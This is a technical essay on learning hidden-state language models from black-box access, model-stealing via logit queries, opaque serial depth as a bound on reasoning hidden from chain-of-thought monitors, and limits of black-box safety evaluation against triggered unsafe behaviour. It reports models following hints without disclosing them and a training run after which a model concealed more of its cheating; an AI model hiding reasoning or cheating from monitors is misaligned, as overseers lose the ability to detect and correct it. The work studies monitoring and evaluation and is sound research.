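Suppose a machine prints 100 bits by tossing a fair coin, then prints one more bit that depends on a secret subset of the 100 positions. The last bit is 0 if those positions hold an even number of 1s and 1 if they hold an odd number, except that one time in ten the machine prints the wrong bit. Finding the subset from many such strings is the problem of learning parity with noise.

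Mossel and Roch (2006) point out in *Learning nonsingular phylogenies and hidden Markov models* that an HMM with four hidden states can produce these strings. The hidden state records the latest bit and whether the count so far is odd or even. The transition table at each position depends on whether that position is in the subset. If the same table must apply at every step, the state must also record the position. That takes four states per symbol, or 404 here, according to Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023) in *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples*.

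The output distribution determines the subset. The true subset predicts the last bit correctly 90% of the time and every other subset only 50% of the time. With 500 strings, the true subset will almost certainly be the only one that is right at least 400 times. But there are about 10³⁰ subsets to test. Kakade and colleagues note that maximum likelihood needs few samples to learn an HMM, but that nobody knows how to compute it efficiently in general.

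If the subset has 50 positions, short patterns reveal nothing about it, because leaving out even one position makes the count equally likely to be odd or even. The spectral algorithm uses only triples of symbols, so it can't distinguish the string from fair coin tosses. Each string gives a linear equation about the subset, but the noise makes a tenth of these equations wrong, and the observer doesn't know which. Without the noise, ordinary algebra could find the subset from little more than 100 strings.

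Cryptographers commonly assume that the problem is hard, though no one has proved it. If they are right, no efficient method can learn every HMM from samples, even when the outputs determine the answer.

Mossel and Roch trace the difficulty to transition tables that have determinant zero but rank greater than one. They give a polynomial-time algorithm for HMMs whose determinants are not too close to zero. Letting the parity machine occasionally stay in the same hidden state makes the determinants nonzero. But the rarer these pauses are, the more strings it takes to detect them, so a machine that barely meets the algorithm's condition is still hard to learn from a realistic amount of data.

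### Asking the machine

In a conditional query, the observer chooses the start of a string, called the history, and receives a continuation sampled from the machine's distribution given that history. An auditor who can write any prompt but gets back only text has this kind of access.

Kakade and colleagues explain why such queries make noisy parity easy. The observer enters 100 bits with a single 1, say at position 7, and reads the last bit. The count is one if position 7 is in the subset and zero if it is not, so nine times out of ten the last bit correctly shows whether the position is in the subset. Taking a majority vote over 25 replies for each of the 100 positions requires 2,500 queries and leaves less than one chance in 10,000 of a mistake. A passive reader could learn from the same strings, but the machine prints a string with exactly one 1 in its first 100 bits only about once in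 10²⁸ attempts.

Token probabilities also solve the problem, even for an observer who cannot choose anything. After any 100 bits, the machine's probability of printing a 1 is either 0.9 or 0.1, which shows whether the count is odd or even. The algebra works again because these probabilities, unlike the printed bits, have no noise.

| Access to the parity machine | What it takes to find the subset |
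|---|---|
| Sampled text | About 500 strings, but no known efficient method |
| Sampled text with token probabilities | Slightly more than 100 strings, then algebra |
| Chosen histories, text only | About 2,500 queries |
| Chosen histories with token probabilities | 100 queries |

Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) learns a deterministic finite machine by testing whether it accepts particular strings. Kakade and colleagues extended this result to HMMs by introducing conditional queries. They proved that an observer who can request exact conditional probabilities can efficiently learn any HMM. For observers who get only samples, their proof needed an extra condition, which they called high fidelity. Liu and Moitra removed that condition in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024).

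### The rank of a sequence distribution

Liu and Moitra's theorem covers a larger class of distributions than HMMs. For a distribution over strings of a fixed total length, each t gives a table with a row for every history h of length t and a column for every possible future f, where each entry is the probability of f given h. The distribution has rank S if this table has rank at most S for every t.

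An HMM with S hidden states has rank at most S. If the belief state after history h gives hidden state i a probability of bᵢ(h), then

P(f | h) = Σᵢ bᵢ(h) P(f | i),

with the sum over the S states. Every row is therefore a weighted sum of the same S rows.

For example, if the two-state machine with the noisy display starts in its steady state, the next symbol is a 1 with probability 0.701 after the history 11, 0.299 after 00 and 0.460 after 10. The row for 10 is 0.40 times the row for 11 plus 0.60 times the row for 00, and these weights are correct for futures of any length.

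Any HMM with the same outputs has at least as many hidden states as the rank, but this bound can be loose. The parity machine with 404 states has rank 2, because the only part of its history that affects the future is whether the count is odd or even. A process with low rank can therefore still be hard to learn from samples.

### How the algorithm works

Liu and Moitra's algorithm repeats a query with the same history many times to estimate the probability of each next symbol. It multiplies these estimates to get the probabilities of longer strings, and stores each one so that later calculations are consistent with earlier ones.

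For each length, the algorithm then looks for at most S histories whose rows span the others, as 11 and 00 do in the example. It chooses them to keep the weights small, since large weights magnify errors. The full table is too big to write down, as histories of 20 symbols from an alphabet of ten would need 10²⁰ rows, so the algorithm uses a random sample of histories and futures. The sample may miss rare histories, so the spanning set is good for most histories, weighted by their probability, but not necessarily for all.

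To generate a string, the algorithm describes the current history by its weights on the spanning histories and uses these weights to compute the probabilities of the next symbol. For example, it describes the history 10 by weights on 11 and 00. If the next symbol is a 1, it describes the new history, 101, by weights on 111 and 001. The weight on 111 is 0.61, up from 0.40 on 11, because a 1 was more likely after 11 than after 00. The algorithm then changes basis by rewriting 111 and 001 in terms of the spanning histories of length three. It repeats this change of basis after every symbol.

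If the estimates contain errors, repeated changes of basis can make both the weights and the errors grow exponentially. One remedy is to replace each result with the nearest distribution that has small weights. But with ordinary measures of distance, this replacement can be twice as far from the truth as the original estimate, so twenty replacements could multiply an error by about a million.

Liu and Moitra avoid this by measuring distance with relative entropy. If w is the current estimate, they choose the distribution q with small weights that minimizes D(q‖w). For every other distribution p with small weights,

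D(p‖q) ≤ D(p‖w).

The true distribution is very close to one of these, so the replacement increases the estimate's distance from the truth by at most a small approximation error. Errors then add up over the length of the string instead of multiplying.

The number of queries and the running time grow polynomially with rank, alphabet size, string length and the inverse of the permitted error. The error is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the original and the copy give to the same event. The copy can therefore be badly wrong about what follows a very rare history. Once the algorithm has finished, it can generate any number of strings without querying the original again.

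### Recovering the width of a production model

The first work on real language models studied next-token logits. A transformer's hidden width, the number of final activations that its output matrix W turns into logits, is usually much smaller than its vocabulary. Once an observer has collected lists of logits from enough different prompts, every new list is therefore a weighted sum of earlier ones. The rank of the collection is a lower bound on the width, and equals it if the model uses every dimension.

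Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this to find that two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, have widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They first tested the method on six open models and came within one of the true width for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the method gave 757 instead of the true width of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

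For less than $20, Carlini and colleagues also recovered the output matrices of ada and babbage, but only up to multiplication by an unknown invertible matrix. They proved that the outputs cannot determine an output matrix exactly, because two transformers can have different output matrices and different final activations that multiply to give the same logits.

Commercial services at the time disclosed only a few log-probabilities, but they let users raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens, so users could reconstruct the full list of logits. After Carlini and colleagues told the providers, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the method harder or more expensive. An auditor who gets only a few log-probabilities per token and has no way to adjust the logits cannot use this method directly.

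### The extended logit matrix

The width limits a model's predictions for the next token, but Liu and Moitra's method needs structure in longer futures. Real language models do not have low rank in the sense of their theorem. A sentence that is likely to continue a recipe has almost no probability after the opening of a legal contract, so the rows of the table hardly overlap and none is a weighted sum of the others. Even if a model only writes 20 random bits and then repeats them, the rank is over a million, because each of the 2²⁰ possible histories at the halfway point has a different future.

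Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, look for the structure in logarithms instead. Their extended logit matrix has a row for each history h and a column for each pair of a future f and a token z. The entry is

L(z | hf) = ln P(z | hf) − average over all tokens z′ of ln P(z′ | hf),

where hf is the history followed by the future. Subtracting the average removes the normalizing constant of the softmax, which would otherwise spoil the linear structure. A model has logit rank d if no such table has a rank above d. The copying task needs a logit rank of only 21 for an approximation as close as one likes.

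A model with a small hidden width can still have a high logit rank. Suppose the width is one, so that the next-token logits are always the same list of numbers multiplied by a factor that depends on the text so far. With an alphabet of two letters, there are 1,024 histories and 1,024 futures of ten letters each. The table of factors for every pair of history and future could contain any numbers, so its rank could be 1,024.

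Golowich and colleagues tested four trained transformers (OLMo-1b, OLMo-7b, Llama-1b and Gemma-1b) and one trained non-transformer (Mamba-1.4b). They took about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from Wikipedia and kept 50 likely tokens for each future, which gave a table of 10,000 rows and 500,000 columns. To see how well a low-rank table could approximate it, they computed its singular values, which measure how much each successive direction contributes. The i-th largest singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−α).

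When the exponent α is above 1/2, some fixed rank is enough for any chosen relative error, no matter how large the table is. Below 1/2, the necessary rank grows in proportion to the table's size. The exponent was 0.536 for OLMo-7b and slightly above 1/2 for most of the other tables. It was 0.374 for an untrained copy of OLMo-1b, so the structure comes from training and not from the architecture alone.

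The fitted exponent of 0.536 is only slightly above the threshold of 1/2, so the relative error of the best approximation to an unlimited table falls very slowly, as the rank to the power −0.036. Halving the error would take a rank more than 200 million times as large. Golowich and colleagues expect the same power law to hold for larger tables, but they report that the fitted exponent tends to fall slightly as they add histories and futures. It is therefore uncertain whether the exponent stays above 1/2 for all plausible text.

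### An equivalent recurrent network

A model with exactly low logit rank is equivalent to a simple recurrent network. The network's state x is a list of d numbers. It computes the logits for the next token as Bx, where B is a matrix, and after token z it replaces x with A_z x, where A_z is a matrix specific to that token. The matrices may depend on the position in the text. In 2017, Foerster and colleagues proposed a version whose matrices are the same at every position, because its workings are easy to interpret.

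Golowich and colleagues prove that a network of this kind, with a state of d numbers, can reproduce a language model on texts of a fixed length if and only if the model's logit rank is at most d. Here, each table compares histories of the same length. If the state after the history is x and the future consists of the tokens u and v, the logits are B A_v A_u x, apart from the centring. For each future, the logits are a fixed linear function of the d numbers in x, so the table's rank cannot exceed d.

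The reverse construction uses d histories of each length whose rows span the rest. The network's state is the list of weights that expresses the current history's row as a combination of these d rows. The matrix A_z is the change of basis after adding the token z, much as in Liu and Moitra's algorithm.

### Learning from logit queries

The parity machine also has logit rank 2, so learning such networks from samples is as hard as learning noisy parity. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) therefore assumes that the observer can make logit queries, which return the log-probabilities of every token after a chosen history. The paper proves that polynomially many such queries are enough to copy a model whose logit rank is approximately low.

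Sampled text may not be enough for this method, because a weighted sum of logits can depend on events too rare to observe. Suppose two tokens have logits of 40 and 0 after one history and 40 and 20 after another. The second token has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ after the first history and 2 × 10⁻⁹ after the second, so samples from the two will look the same. But if the algorithm multiplies either history's logits by a weight of 1/40, the second token's probability becomes 0.27 for the first history and 0.38 for the second.

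The algorithm builds its list of futures as it runs. It tests its current approximation on sampled texts and looks for a future on which the predicted logits are wrong. If it finds one, it adds that future to the list and starts again. Each addition reveals a direction the list did not cover, which can happen only about d times per position in a space of d dimensions. To keep the weights from growing, the algorithm solves a system of linear constraints for all positions at once. It cannot use Liu and Moitra's relative-entropy step, because with logits, finding the nearest distribution is no longer a convex problem.

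Real models have approximately low logit rank only on fairly ordinary text, which is a problem for an algorithm that might query strange strings. Golowich and colleagues therefore limit the queries to strings made from pieces of two sampled texts, with one arbitrary token after each piece.

The proof also requires the rank-d approximation to have an average logit error of at most 1/d^C, where C is a large constant. For OLMo2-1b, the measured error fell only as about 1/d^0.1 for ranks between 5 and 500, so halving it would take about 1,000 times the rank. The theorem therefore does not yet guarantee an accurate copy of a real language model.

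Golowich and colleagues got readable sentences by applying a simplified version of the algorithm, with a rank of 4,000, to TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. In one result, an upset baby bear "still soundly looked down the newspaper".

### Same behaviour, different steps

These methods recover a compact model of the original's behaviour. Even a perfect copy would leave many possible mechanisms in the identified set, because no query can distinguish between mechanisms with the same output probabilities.

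The copy's internal state depends partly on arbitrary choices. Choosing different spanning histories multiplies the recurrent network's state by an invertible matrix, but the logits stay the same because the matrix cancels out, as it did for equivalent HMMs. The copy that the December 2025 algorithm learns may not be such a network.

The low-rank structure may reflect language more than the model. Golowich and colleagues found that the approximate linear relationships among histories overlap substantially between every pair of trained models they compared, including pairs of Mamba and a transformer. An observer who finds these relationships in a model's outputs therefore learns little about its architecture. Checking whether a network's activations hold something like a belief state requires white-box access.

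Two very different mechanisms can produce the parity machine's behaviour. One updates after each bit and stores only whether the number of 1s in the secret subset so far is odd or even. Another stores all 100 bits and counts the 1s in the subset only at the end. Both have rank 2 and give the same distribution of replies to every query. The replies reveal the secret subset, but not whether the machine counted along the way or all at once before the last bit.

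## How much serial computation can stay out of the text

Someone who knows how a system is designed can sometimes set an upper limit on its hidden activity, which is impossible from its outputs alone. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can perform in sequence before it emits a token. Anyone who knows the architecture can calculate this limit without seeing any text.

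### Why long chains pass through tokens

In a transformer, each layer's activations at a token position depend only on the previous layer's activations at that position and earlier ones. A result from the top layer can therefore reach the bottom layer only if the model emits a token and then reads it.

Suppose a calculation has 1,000 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, and a network can do at most 130 of them in a single pass. The calculation then takes at least eight passes, with seven tokens in between. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue on these grounds that models have to think out loud to do hard tasks. A monitor can read this thinking in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

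The argument applies only if the calculation has no shortcut. For example, a machine that checks whether 100 bits contain an odd or even number of 1s takes about 100 steps if it updates its count after each bit. But it can finish in seven rounds if it combines all the bits in pairs at the same time, then does the same with the 50 results, and so on. A useful measure of serial computation therefore has to depend on the function a network computes, not on one way of computing it.

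### Opaque serial depth

Complexity theory measures serial computation by circuit depth. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) applies this measure to language models. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a piecewise smooth function to one number. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Adding n numbers takes a depth of log₂ n, rounded up, because the gates can add many pairs at once.

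The depth of a neural network f is the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function:

Depth(f) = min { longest path in C : C computes f }.

The size of C must be at most polynomial in the number of weights. Without this condition, a giant lookup table would give almost any function a small depth.

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that a model can carry out between two points marked as readable, such as tokens. If every token is readable, this depth equals the depth of a single pass through the network, however much the model writes.

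Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Part of the network | Operations on the longest path | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply (1), ReLU (1) | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply (1), add four products (2), ReLU (1) | 4 |
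| Output | Multiply (1), add four products (2) | 3 |

The total is 9, which is an upper bound because a shallower circuit might compute the same function. In this example the true depth is 1, because with fixed weights and a single input, the output is a piecewise linear function of one number, which the definition allows as a single gate. Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is usually infeasible, so published figures are upper bounds.

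Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated the bounds for Google's open Gemma 3 models by hand. The smallest model has 26 layers. In 22 of them, each token can draw on only the latest 512 tokens, and each of these layers takes 169 levels. The other four layers cover the whole text, and each takes 181 levels at the maximum length of 32,768 tokens. The input and output stages add 48 levels, so the bound is 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490 levels.

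| Model | Layers | Upper bound at maximum text length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The length of the text hardly matters. Doubling it adds only eight levels to the bound for the smallest model.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that calculates bounds from a model's code. Its bounds are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand. It gave 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They concluded that mixture-of-experts designs are probably shallower, although their example had 28 layers and a text of 512 tokens, while the Gemma model had 48 layers and a text of 128,000. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used the same program on the newer Gemma 4 family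 and got the opposite order, with 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts model and 13,750 for a slightly larger ordinary one. Neither comparison settles which design is deeper, because all these figures are upper bounds.

### How the bound grows in other designs

The table shows how the bound grows, up to constant factors, with the number of layers L, the activation width D, the text length T and the number of reasoning steps R.

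| Design | Growth of the upper bound |
|---|---|
| Transformer with readable tokens | L (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D |
| Transformer with continuous latent reasoning | R L (log T + log D) |
| Model with unreadable long-term memory | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

A recurrent network passes an internal state from each position to the next, so a chain of hidden computation can be as long as the text. Some recurrent designs are much shallower than this suggests. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) points out that Mamba, a popular recurrent design, has an equivalent parallel form that is only moderately deeper than a transformer.

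In continuous latent reasoning, the model feeds its final activations back into its first layer instead of choosing a token. If a network as deep as Gemma 3 1B did this 1,000 times, the bound would rise to about 4.5 million. An unreadable memory removes the bound, because each stored item can depend on earlier ones through any number of previous sessions.

A looped transformer sends its activations through the same layers several times before it emits a token. Looping the whole network k times multiplies the depth by k. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) described reports that OpenAI had used this method in part of its Astra model. Some researchers were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the method further. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist,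 as replying that the depth of Astra's computation graph is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

Sheffield and colleagues note that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as those models. Outside observers cannot check Astra's depth from its text, since networks of different depths can produce the same outputs. Unless the architecture is public, a black-box monitor who relies on a depth bound has to trust the developer.

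### What counts as a readable step

DiffusionGemma, which Google released in 2026, starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a list of numbers. If these lists are unreadable, Engels and colleagues calculate a bound of 608,016 on the model's opaque serial depth, which is 28.6 times the bound for the corresponding Gemma 4 model. The bound falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma 4 figure, if the lists are readable. In practice the model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which reduces the larger bound by about two thirds.

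Each list is a weighted mixture of the numerical representations of possible tokens. When Engels and colleagues kept only the tokens with a probability above 3% in these mixtures, the model did as well as before on tests of mathematics, science and programming. Even in the first revisions, more than 85% of these tokens matched or resembled tokens at or near the same position in the final text. This is good evidence for the smaller figure, although a few tokens remained unexplained.

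The smaller figure also depends on someone reading the intermediate revisions. In one test, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out later terms and then replaced it, so the 3 was absent from the finished text. The larger figure applies to an observer who sees only that text.

The same applies to private reasoning. Suppose a model as deep as Gemma 3 1B writes 10,000 tokens that the provider does not disclose. Its developer can read a token after at most 4,490 levels, but the user's prompt and the visible reply may be about 45 million levels apart.

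Sheffield and colleagues, who did their work at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published a rival definition in November 2026. They call it NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. A step counts as readable under three conditions:

- Pre-training taught the model to produce human-understandable material at that step, such as text, code or images.
- Later changes have not added outputs without a meaning from that training.
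- Nobody has modified the model to treat the outputs as a different kind of data, such as encoded activations.

These conditions allow a company to calculate the depth before it trains the model. The tradeoff is that ordinary later training, such as reinforcement learning, cannot make a step unreadable under this definition, even if the resulting text is gibberish. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would instead examine what the step's contents reveal and what the training rewarded. The two approaches classify some systems differently:

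| What the model passes on | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Sheffield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning after very heavy reinforcement learning | May stop being readable | Readable |
| Weighted mixtures of ordinary tokens | Readable | Unreadable |
| Successive drafts made only of tokens | Readable | Readable |
| Final activations trained only to be useful | Probably unreadable | Unreadable |

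Sheffield and colleagues classify DiffusionGemma's intermediate lists as unreadable. They acknowledge the evidence that researchers can often interpret the lists, but doubt that interpretation methods can fully replace readable reasoning, and expect these methods to work less well on larger models.

They also use different gates. Each gate can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so it can do several simple operations at once, and a circuit can have at most 10²⁶ gates. This reduces the bound for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954. For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and text length S, they give the approximation

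NLS depth ≈ L (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where the brackets mean rounding up. For Gemma 3 1B it gives 1,976. Depth figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same gates and similar effort to find shortcuts. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies with secret architectures report their depth as a multiple of a public model's.

### What a limit in the thousands excludes

A depth bound implies a minimum number of tokens. If a calculation needs a million dependent levels and each pass provides at most 4,490, it must go through at least 222 intermediate tokens. The bound does not require those tokens to describe the calculation in terms a reader would understand.

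It is harder to say which tasks need so many levels. SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function, mixes its input in 64 successive rounds, so applying it 100 times, each time to the previous result, takes 6,400 rounds. If each round needs at least one level and there is no shortcut, Gemma 3 1B cannot compute the result before it emits a token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a task more relevant to monitoring, planning under uncertainty. Under widely believed conjectures, no circuits of logarithmic depth and reasonable size can solve this problem in general. That result describes how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, but it does not establish how many levels are needed to plan a particular act of sabotage.

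The limit also allows a great deal of parallel work. A network can check a million candidates simultaneously and combine the results in 20 levels. Even tracking a hidden process can take few serial steps. After 1,000 symbols from the two-state machine with the noisy display, an ideal observer's belief state depends on a product of 1,000 two-by-two tables. Combining the tables in pairs takes ten rounds of two levels each. An observer who knows only that a model's depth is at most 4,490 therefore cannot rule out that the model does this in a single pass.

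Sheffield and colleagues propose also tracking the total number of operations in any group of models that communicate through unreadable states. Such a group could do far more hidden computation than one model, even if its longest serial chain were no longer than the single model's.

Most of the levels in a transformer are not reasoning steps in any ordinary sense. In Gemma 3 1B, multiplying by a weight matrix typically takes 12 levels, 11 of them to add up the products. In an extreme case, DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeatedly rescales small tables of 16 numbers, which adds 12,200 levels even though the operation has no learned weights and cannot plausibly do any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their definition.

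The bound limits what an architecture allows and does not measure what a trained model does, so a network with random weights has the same calculated bound as a trained one. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without written steps when their base models predict text more accurately. This ability can improve without any change in depth. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) found that frontier models already do some consequential computation without leaving a readable trace.

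For current transformers, a bound on serial depth in the thousands rules out few computations that a monitor could confidently identify. The bound is more useful for comparing designs. Sheffield and colleagues find no open model with written reasoning whose bound is above 17,000. They expect depth to grow by about 22% a year if past trends continue, while a switch to continuous latent reasoning could multiply it by thousands at once.

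### Whether needed reasoning appears in the text

Experiments can test more directly whether models write down the reasoning they need. In 2025, Emmons and colleagues gave Gemini models hints that pointed to wrong answers. The models often followed simple hints without mentioning them, but usually wrote out their working when a hint required calculation. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, October 2026) repeated the experiment on eleven models from six families.

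Each model received 60 graduate-level science questions that it could answer correctly in at least two of four attempts. A simple hint stated a wrong answer in data attached to the question. A complex hint gave a rule for calculating a wrong answer, such as (X + D) mod 4, where a result of 0 means option A, 1 means B and so on. If X is 23 and D is 3, their sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hint points to option C. Another model judged whether the written reasoning mentioned the simple hint or showed the calculation for the complex one.

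Dhoot and colleagues measured how often a model followed a hint without disclosing it, then subtracted how often it chose the same wrong answer with no hint. For simple hints, the difference was positive for all eleven models, from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it was close to zero for most models. The largest exception was Qwen3.5-122B at 17 points, but it was given a different kind of hint. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-32B were each at 5 points. Claude Opus 4.8 often followed complex hints, but almost always showed its working.

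They then measured how much models needed written reasoning to decode five kinds of complex hint, by comparing their accuracy with and without it. Most models needed it to find the remainder of a product of large numbers. It raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 points and Opus 4.8's by at most 12. Most models could solve the short logic puzzles without written reasoning, but gpt-oss-120b could not. The need for written reasoning therefore depends on both the model and the task.

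The depth bound does not explain these results, because the models that failed without written reasoning did so on tasks that need far less depth than a typical architecture allows. A circuit with a few dozen levels could decode any of the hints. The products also have a shortcut, since a product's remainder after division by four depends only on the last two digits of each number. Current models may be much easier to monitor than the bound alone would guarantee, but that margin can shrink as they improve.

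Models usually showed their working even when they could decode a hint without writing anything. For every combination of model and hint type, they followed the hint without mentioning it at most 30% of the time. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training encourages models to show their working, and warn that training against a monitor could remove this habit. They had not told the models to hide anything, and could not tell whether a model that ignored a complex hint was unable to decode it or could decode it but did not use it.

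Direct training pressure on a model's written reasoning can make the model less likely to mention when it cheats. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run at Google that applied such pressure. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. This kind of training changes the weights but not the architecture, so the calculated depth would have been the same before and after the run.

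## What limited and unrepresentative sampling does to black-box bounds

Most of the theorems so far assume that the observer knows the exact probability of every output. A real monitor has a finite sample, often from contexts unlike those where people will use the model. With too little data, a valid bound can become too weak to use, and an estimate can fall on the wrong side of the true value. If the data come from the wrong contexts, collecting more from the same contexts may not help.

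### Reversals that never appear

Seifert points out that the probability of observing a reversed trajectory falls exponentially with its length. On the three-state ring, a run of 20 jumps is entirely clockwise with probability (2/3)²⁰, or about 1 in 3,300, and entirely counter-clockwise with probability (1/3)²⁰, or about 1 in 3.5 billion. A record of a million jumps therefore contains about 300 such clockwise runs and almost certainly none of their reversals.

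If a block appears in the record and its reversal does not, the block estimator divides by zero and returns infinity. To avoid this, Roldán and Parrondo either left out such blocks, which lowers the estimate, or added a small number to every count. They tested both repairs on a million steps of a flashing ratchet with nothing hidden. When they left blocks out, the estimate dropped suddenly once the energy steps in the landscape reached about ten times the thermal energy kT, and blocks of three failed earlier than pairs. Adding to the counts extended the accurate range. They also tried a method based on data compression, but it slightly overestimated the true value in a three-state test, so it does not guarantee a lower bound.

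By their rule of thumb, n data points capture only energy jumps below kT ln n, which is about 14 kT for a million points. McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that a similar logarithmic limit applies to every method that makes no assumptions about the distributions. A high-confidence lower bound on relative entropy from N independent samples can rarely exceed ln N.

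The idea of their proof also applies to time reversal. Suppose we mix a process with its own reversal, so that each recorded trace has a 1/N chance of running backwards. The probability that none of N traces runs backwards is about 37%, and the data then look exactly like data from the original process. But the irreversibility of the mixture is at most ln N, because no trace can be more than N times as likely as its reversal. A method that is valid for the mixture therefore cannot often report a value above ln N for the original.

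For example, the ring produces 69.3 units of entropy in 100 units of time. An assumption-free lower bound computed from a million separate recordings of that length could rarely exceed 13.8. An observer who knows that the ring is a Markov chain with the same rates at every state needs only one recording, because its roughly 300 jumps are enough to estimate both rates.

Methods that handle missing reversals rely on similar knowledge. *Effective estimation of entropy production with lacking data* (2023) derives a lower bound for Markov jump processes that still works when some jumps appear in only one direction. *Excursion-Resolved Thermodynamic Inference without Observing Reverse Transitions* tests its bound on a six-state network in which the observer sees both directions of two links. In that test, the bound was tighter than the standard waiting-time bound and stayed below the true value.

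### Hidden states that look almost alike

Suppose the two states of the machine with the noisy display emit a 1 with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, and still persist with probability 0.9. The machine is as identifiable as before, but the covariance of neighbouring symbols is now only 0.01² × 0.8 = 0.00008. Estimating this covariance from n symbols gives a standard error of about 0.25/√n, so it takes roughly ten million symbols to bring the error down to the size of the covariance itself. Combining the covariances at all lags reduces this to about 3.5 million.

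Those symbols are enough only to suspect that something links them. Learning the parameters takes far more. The symmetric machine and its rival have the same pair statistics but differ in the average product of three consecutive deviations from the mean. That difference is now only 0.00000037, and the standard error doesn't shrink to that size until there are about 110 billion symbols.

Abraham, Gassiat and Naulet (2021), in *Fundamental limits for learning hidden Markov model parameters*, worked out how this cost grows for any HMM with two hidden states. Let s be the smallest switching probability that the observer considers possible. Let λ be the smallest factor by which the link between hidden states shrinks at each step, which is 0.8 in the example. Let ζ be the smallest distance between the two emission distributions, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences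 in their probabilities. The parameters become learnable when the number of symbols is of the order of

n ≈ 1 / (s²λ⁴ζ⁶).

This is about 650 for the original machine and about 5 × 10¹¹ for emission probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. These figures are a rough guide, because the theorem doesn't specify the constant factors and its proof that no method can do better applies only when λ and ζ are small. The sixth power matters most, since halving the difference between the emission distributions multiplies the required sample by 64.

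Earlier experiments found that the standard fitting algorithm performs poorly when emissions are similar. Abraham and colleagues attribute this mainly to a lack of information in the data, which a better algorithm would not fix. A monitor would face the same difficulty with a hidden setting that only slightly changes a model's choice of words.

### Contexts that the tests miss

Some behaviour is easy to recognise but occurs only in rare contexts. If a model misbehaves with probability 1 in 100,000 per test, the chance that 100,000 independent tests all miss it is (1 − 1/100,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300,000 tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) notes that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions a day. At the same rate, a billion prompts would produce about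 10,000 instances of the misbehaviour.

The problem is worse if the context is more common in actual use than in testing. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car that its makers rarely tested in snow, bought by someone who lives where it always snows. The paper represents such cases by a hidden switch in the model. On certain inputs, called triggers, the switch is on and the model behaves unsafely. On all other inputs, its outputs have exactly the same distribution as those of a safe model. The theorems use four quantities:

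- ε is the probability that an input from the test distribution is a trigger.
- δ is the probability that an input in actual use is a trigger.
- L is the difference in average loss between triggers and other inputs, where loss runs from 0 to 1.
- m is the number of tests.

A passive evaluator draws m inputs at random from the test distribution, sees the outputs and estimates the average loss in actual use. Srivastava proves that, for either the safe model or the unsafe one, the expected error of any such estimate is at least

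(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

The factor (1 − ε)ᵐ is the probability that none of the tests contains a trigger. In that case the evaluator sees the same results for both models and has to give them the same estimate. Their true losses differ by at least δL, so the estimate must be wrong for at least one of them. This argument supports a bound twice as large.

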